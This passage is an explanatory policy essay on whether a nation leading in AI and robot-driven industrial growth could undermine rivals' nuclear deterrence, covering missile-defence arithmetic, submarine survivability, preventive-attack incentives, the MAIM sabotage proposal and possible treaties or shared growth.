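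A leader could also try to meet Pimpale's standard without occupying a rival. It might stop the rival from developing stronger technology by destroying the rival's chip factories, data centres and power stations, and attacking again whenever they were rebuilt. This would take far fewer forces than an occupation, but the leader would have to find every important site, including those underground, and keep up the attacks for years. Pimpale counts the willingness to do that as part of the advantage. Robots would spare the attacker's soldiers, but voters in a democracy might not accept killing people in another country indefinitely to keep it from catching up.

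## Whether nuclear weapons would cancel the advantage

Repeatedly bombing a rival's chip factories to stop it catching up would be far riskier if the rival had nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a nuclear response that would do the attacker more harm than the attack could justify. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive the attacker's first strike, an ability strategists call a second-strike capability. The United States divides its long-range weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers so that no single kind of attack can destroy them all. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, and Britain relies only on submarines.

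### Why a larger army might not be enough

A nuclear-armed country can destroy its enemy's cities even while its own army is losing. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares ordinary war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will probably accept more risk than one that merely wants to win. Robot factories would therefore help much less in a nuclear crisis than in an ordinary war.

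North Korea is Fearon's main example. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output. Yet they have little power to make it do anything it strongly opposes. A country that doubled its output every year would gain a lead of about that size in a decade over an initially equal rival that didn't grow. North Korea is an imperfect test because it could also do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional weapons. But the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States still has limited influence over the issues Russia cares about most.

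Nuclear deterrence has limits. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) expect a country with far better AI to win proxy wars more easily, even if it never dares to invade another nuclear power. If China had that lead, they argue, the United States could still defend its own territory but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over the South China Sea. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a large production lead could still give a country great power over most of the world. Some countries without nuclear weapons might respond by building their own.

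### How many warheads would get through

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that an industrial explosion could overcome deterrence by producing thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Better sensors would also help the leading country find weapons before their owner could launch them.

Winter-Levy says that one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. The table shows what would happen if it launched all of them. The last column uses the 55% success rate that Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* gives for current American interceptors, and assumes that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently.

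| Share of warheads intercepted | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one gets through | Interceptors needed per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Almost certain | 3 |
| 99% | 2 | 87% | 6 |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% | 9 |

On these assumptions, tripling the interceptors from 600 to 1,800 would cut the expected number of explosions by a factor of 100. The United States has only 44 interceptors, enough to fire six at each of seven warheads, but a robot economy could easily build a few thousand.

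The weak point is the assumption that interceptors fail independently. If decoys fooled the sensors, or the software had a fault, all the interceptors aimed at a warhead might miss. If the chance of such a failure were 5%, building more interceptors could not reduce the risk of a catastrophe below about 5%. Nobody could find out the true risk in advance, because no country can test its defences against a real nuclear attack.

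Paying for missile defenses is a smaller obstacle than knowing that they would work. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. That is a little over half a percent of American GDP a year, and an economy that had doubled three times could buy eight such systems for the same share of its output.

A leader could combine defence with a first strike. If the strike destroyed 90% of a rival's weapons and the defences stopped 90% of the rest, only 1% would get through. Russia has roughly 1,700 warheads deployed, so that would still mean about 17 nuclear explosions.

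Strategists disagree about whether so few nuclear weapons would deter an attack. Most academics think they would, because losing even a handful of cities would outweigh almost any gain. The American government has long held that limiting the damage matters, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. These views are compatible, since a government might care enormously about that difference once a war had begun and still never choose to start a war in which it would lose two cities. A country in the middle of an industrial explosion would have especially little reason to start one, because it could become several times richer just by waiting.

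### Pimpale's argument that an AI lead could break deterrence

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that deterrence has lasted because overcoming it is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a country can preserve its deterrent cheaply by building more missiles. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then afford huge networks of sensors and interceptors, while a rival with weaker AI would still pay the old prices.

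In the essay's example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while a missile still costs $1 million. A tenfold cut would only make an interceptor as cheap as a missile, and the leader would need several interceptors for each missile.

Pimpale's evidence on costs also supports a smaller saving. At two rocket companies, research and development made up 28–48% of spending and administration another 21–22%. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. Some of the remaining spending pays for office work at the company or its suppliers, but much of it pays for materials and manual labour. On these figures, a tenfold saving would probably require cheaper manufacturing as well as cheaper engineering, although Pimpale says the forecast doesn't depend on robots.

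In the longer essay, Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough AI lead could gain the ability to disarm a rival in two to five years. Only the United States and China could plausibly try. The estimate depends on the lead lasting that long. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If China had equally good AI seven months later, it could use that AI to design countermeasures long before the United States finished building a system to disarm it. Pimpale thinks the lead could widen as AI speeds up its own development and governments impose more secrecy. The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast about AI, since the factories would matter only if the lead lasted for years.

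Pimpale gives the threatened country three main options. It could build more weapons and keep them at higher alert, but it would fall behind if the leader could add defences more cheaply. It could try to close the AI gap by disrupting the leader's supply chain or sabotaging its AI projects, but this would only work early on, and the most extreme attacks would probably start a war. It could also propose a treaty, but the leader might see no reason to sign.

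### The case that deterrence would hold

Fearon thinks that even a state with superintelligent AI would struggle to disarm a well-prepared opponent, because thousands of steps would have to work the first time. If an attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each of a country's ten submarines at sea, it would have only about a 60% chance of destroying all ten. Even at 99% each, at least one submarine would survive about one time in ten, perhaps carrying 200 warheads.

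Submarines are also very hard to find. The oceans are vast and noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided underwater. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least the next 20 years.

That forecast could fail if AI greatly accelerated research. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which undersea sensing begins to advance ten times faster in 2030. By 2040, it would have made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. Submarine fleets have also been temporarily vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, though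 never good enough to be sure of destroying them all.

The threatened country would also respond. It could disperse its mobile missiles more widely, build decoys and shelters, and enlarge its arsenal. It could also develop weapons that missile defences can't stop, as Russia is doing with a nuclear-powered torpedo. Many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced AI, and they only have to leave the attacker uncertain. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, asks whether a president would trust an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

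Some of these protections would themselves be dangerous. If a government feared that a sudden attack would kill its leaders, it might let more officers launch weapons or set up a system to launch them automatically. Goldstein and Salib warn that such measures would greatly increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. They could therefore preserve deterrence but make nuclear war more likely.

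### What more output could do without new technology

Extra factories could supply more of anything that already works, such as interceptors, satellites and undersea sensors. Detecting a quiet submarine across a whole ocean, or reliably distinguishing a warhead from a good decoy, would take research as well as factories. Most of the rival's countermeasures use existing technology. A lead in production alone therefore threatens deterrence much less than a lead in both production and research.

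A large enough lead in output could still make up for the higher cost of defence. Using Pimpale's original figures, a leader that fired six interceptors at each missile would have to spend $60 million for every $1 million its rival spent. If the leader's output were 60 times the rival's, a lead of almost six doublings, it could do this without devoting a larger share of its economy to the contest than the rival did. If the rival gave each missile nine cheap decoys that the leader couldn't recognise, the leader would need about 600 times the rival's output, or more than nine doublings. At the $100,000 price for interceptors, the same defence would take only six times the rival's output, even with the decoys.

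The outcome depends heavily on whether AI makes interceptors cheaper and sensors better. If it does, a lead of two or three doublings in output might be enough to put deterrence in doubt, and a rival could foresee this. Otherwise, nuclear weapons could protect a country against an opponent with dozens of times its output.

### Why a rival might act first

A country that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to act while it still had one. This is the logic of preventive attack, in which a state fights now because it expects to be worse off later. The choice can be written as a rough rule. An attack looks worthwhile if

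W < s × p × L

where W is the cost of attacking, including retaliation, L is the loss from being dominated, p is the chance of being dominated if the country waits, and s is the chance that an attack would prevent it. If L is 100, p is 50% and s is 60%, an attack looks worthwhile when it costs less than 30.

In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND describes three ways to discourage such attacks. Protecting AI facilities lowers s, threatening retaliation raises W, and reassuring the rival lowers p or L. Nuclear weapons already make W enormous for an open attack on another nuclear power, but they raise it much less for sabotage that the victim can't trace.

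Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, whether or not it is correct, so a government might attack to prevent a breakthrough that was never going to happen. He cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders chose a disastrous war partly because peace looked worse. The country that is ahead might be tempted to attack too. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, considers wars to secure an advantage as well as wars to deny one. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the four years when only America had nuclear weapons, so a government with such an advantage will not necessarily use it.

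The speed of change also matters. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country falling behind gradually has little reason to attack, because it never loses much at once by waiting. It has far more reason to attack if it expects a sudden, decisive loss. An industrial explosion would look gradual for the first two years or so. If output then doubled every year or two, a rival might have little time between becoming seriously alarmed and falling too far behind to respond.

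### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on this danger, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect a great power to sabotage any rival AI project that threatens its survival, perhaps starting with cyberattacks and moving to attacks on data centres if those fail. If every country expected this, none would try to race ahead alone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states would be inclined to sabotage such projects anyway, and that MAIM would make the situation more stable.

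Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three steps. It puts a 70% probability on China expecting to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, 60% on China then delaying American AI by at least six months, and 60% on the United States then backing down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the system would work as described. The figures are personal judgements, but they show how a plan can be likely to fail even when each step seems likely to succeed.

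A secure nuclear deterrent weakens the argument because China would have less reason to fear domination and would have to consider American nuclear retaliation before attacking American data centres. There is also no obvious line at which an AI project becomes threatening enough to attack. Delaney replies that an unclear line can still deter, as NATO countries deter Russian aircraft without saying exactly when they would shoot one down.

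Critics also doubt that countries could see the danger in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the plan depends on watching rivals' progress, which is harder than the plan's creators admit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise treats the difficulty of observing AI thresholds as an important difference between AI and nuclear weapons. AI might improve greatly inside a data centre with no change visible from outside.

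### Whether factories would be easier to watch and threaten

An industrial explosion would be much harder to hide, and Winter-Levy expects visible construction to give rivals more time to respond than a hidden advance in analysing intelligence would. A rival might still misjudge what the factories were for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is hard to control by treaty because its civilian and military uses look alike. A factory that could switch from delivery drones to armed ones would pose the same problem.

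Factories are also easier to hit than software, which a country can copy and move. But if the surviving factories can build replacements, an attack may not gain the rival much time. If industry doubles every year, destroying half of it sets the country back one year, and destroying 90% sets it back a little over three. Attacks on that scale would amount to all-out war. Sabotage would work best early, when the new industry still depended on a few power plants or suppliers of chipmaking machines, but the rival might not believe it was in danger by then.

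An open attack on factories would also leave little doubt about who was responsible, which makes retaliation more likely and limited sabotage less attractive. So although factories are better suited to monitoring than software is, they are not clearly a better target for attack.

### Agreements and shared growth

Pimpale suggests that a treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but doubts that the leading country would accept it. Aschenbrenner is also sceptical, because each side would have a strong incentive to break an agreement and race ahead. A treaty would still benefit the leader somewhat by reducing the risk that a frightened rival attacked first.

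In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on missile defence, partly because each side's defences gave the other a reason to build more missiles. The United States withdrew in 2002, and Fearon thinks the withdrawal contributed to Russia's work on weapons that can avoid missile defences. A new limit on interceptors would let countries build as many civilian factories as they liked without directly threatening one another's deterrents. Inspectors could count large interceptor systems more easily than they could judge an AI model's abilities. The agreement would be fragile, though, if robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors within months of a country leaving it.

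Others put less weight on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever happens in the race, for example by making its AI industry more resilient. An advantage of this strategy is that it does not require a rival's consent.

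The leader could also share its growth. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would give it four times the output of an otherwise equal rival. Sharing robot designs early enough to cut the head start to six months would reduce that to 1.4 times. It could share goods or machines too. At that growth rate, a country that gave away a tenth of its factories would replace them in less than two months.

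But the rival could use shared technology to make weapons, and it might not trust a promise that the leader could later break. Delaney doubts that a country could reliably bind itself before gaining overwhelming power, because the usual international pressures would not restrain it afterwards. A promise to share growth would therefore be more convincing if each side kept a nuclear force that the other could not destroy.
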